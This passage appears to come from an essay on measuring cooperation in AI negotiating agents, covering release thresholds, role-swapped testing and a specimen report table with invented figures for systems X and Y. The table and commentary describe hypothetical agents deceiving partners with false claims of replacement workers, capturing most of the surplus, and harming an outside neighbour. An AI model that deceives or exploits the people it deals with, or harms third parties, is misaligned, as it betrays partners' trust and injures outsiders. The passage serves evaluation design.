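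A release decision needs an explicit judgement about what is acceptable. A company might decide not to release a negotiating agent that deceives its partners in more than 1 percent of deals, or that ever leaves an uninformed partner worse off than if there had been no deal. People can debate these limits directly, which is harder if a single cooperation score combines deception and harm to partners.

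The judgement also depends on who the agent will represent and who it will meet. A buyer who wants an agent for A's role may care most about A's gain, while the people it deals with care about B's. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants agents to reach mutually beneficial outcomes even when "exploiter agents" are present, so an evaluator should test the same agent in both roles. For example, an agent that offers EVEN as A but accepts anything as B treats others fairly but is bad at protecting its user.

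A non-evaluative notion seems the better default for measuring cooperation, provided that evaluators always publish the division of gains beside the score. Including fairness in the definition protects readers who see only one number, but it hides why a system failed and doesn't protect outsiders. An evaluative notion is safer if an evaluator can publish only one number and expects people to treat it as an endorsement. In that case, the name of the score should include the standard it uses.

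### A specimen report

A report on systems X and Y could fit in one table. Each system plays A in 100 episodes. As before, X always reaches LOPSIDED, while Y reaches EVEN in 70 episodes and NONE in 30. The figures on proposals, consent, deception and outsiders are invented for this example. Gains are relative to working alone, and A can't interfere with B's solo work.

| Measure | System X | System Y |
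|---|---|---|
| Joint jobs completed | 100 | 70 |
| Joint surplus captured | 100% | 70% |
| A's average gain per episode | 38 | 14 |
| B's average gain per episode | 2 | 14 |
| B's share of the labour in joint jobs | 75% | 50% |
| Jobs on terms that A proposed | 100 | 40 |
| Jobs in which B saw the full terms and could refuse | 100 | 70 |
| Jobs in which A made a false claim that could affect B's decision | 20 | 0 |
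| Jobs that harmed an outsider | 0 | 10, with a loss of 6 each time |

In 20 of its jobs, X falsely told B that another worker was ready to take B's place. B knew what it would earn and how much work it would do, so checking only whether B had seen the terms would miss the deception. In ten of Y's jobs, A and B left waste that a neighbour had to clear up, and the partners' payoffs don't include that work.

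The table doesn't use B's satisfaction in place of its gain. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that people with weaker agents in Anthropic's staff market didn't realize they were losing out. A satisfaction rating could still be a useful extra row.

The summary above the table might state that X completed every job but kept 95 percent of the joint surplus and deceived its partner in a fifth of the jobs. It might add that Y completed 70 percent of its jobs, divided the surplus equally and sometimes harmed a neighbour. Readers could then apply their own definitions. If they exclude only jobs involving deception, X leads 80 to 70. If they apply the quarter-share rule and also exclude jobs that harmed the neighbour, Y leads 60 to 0.
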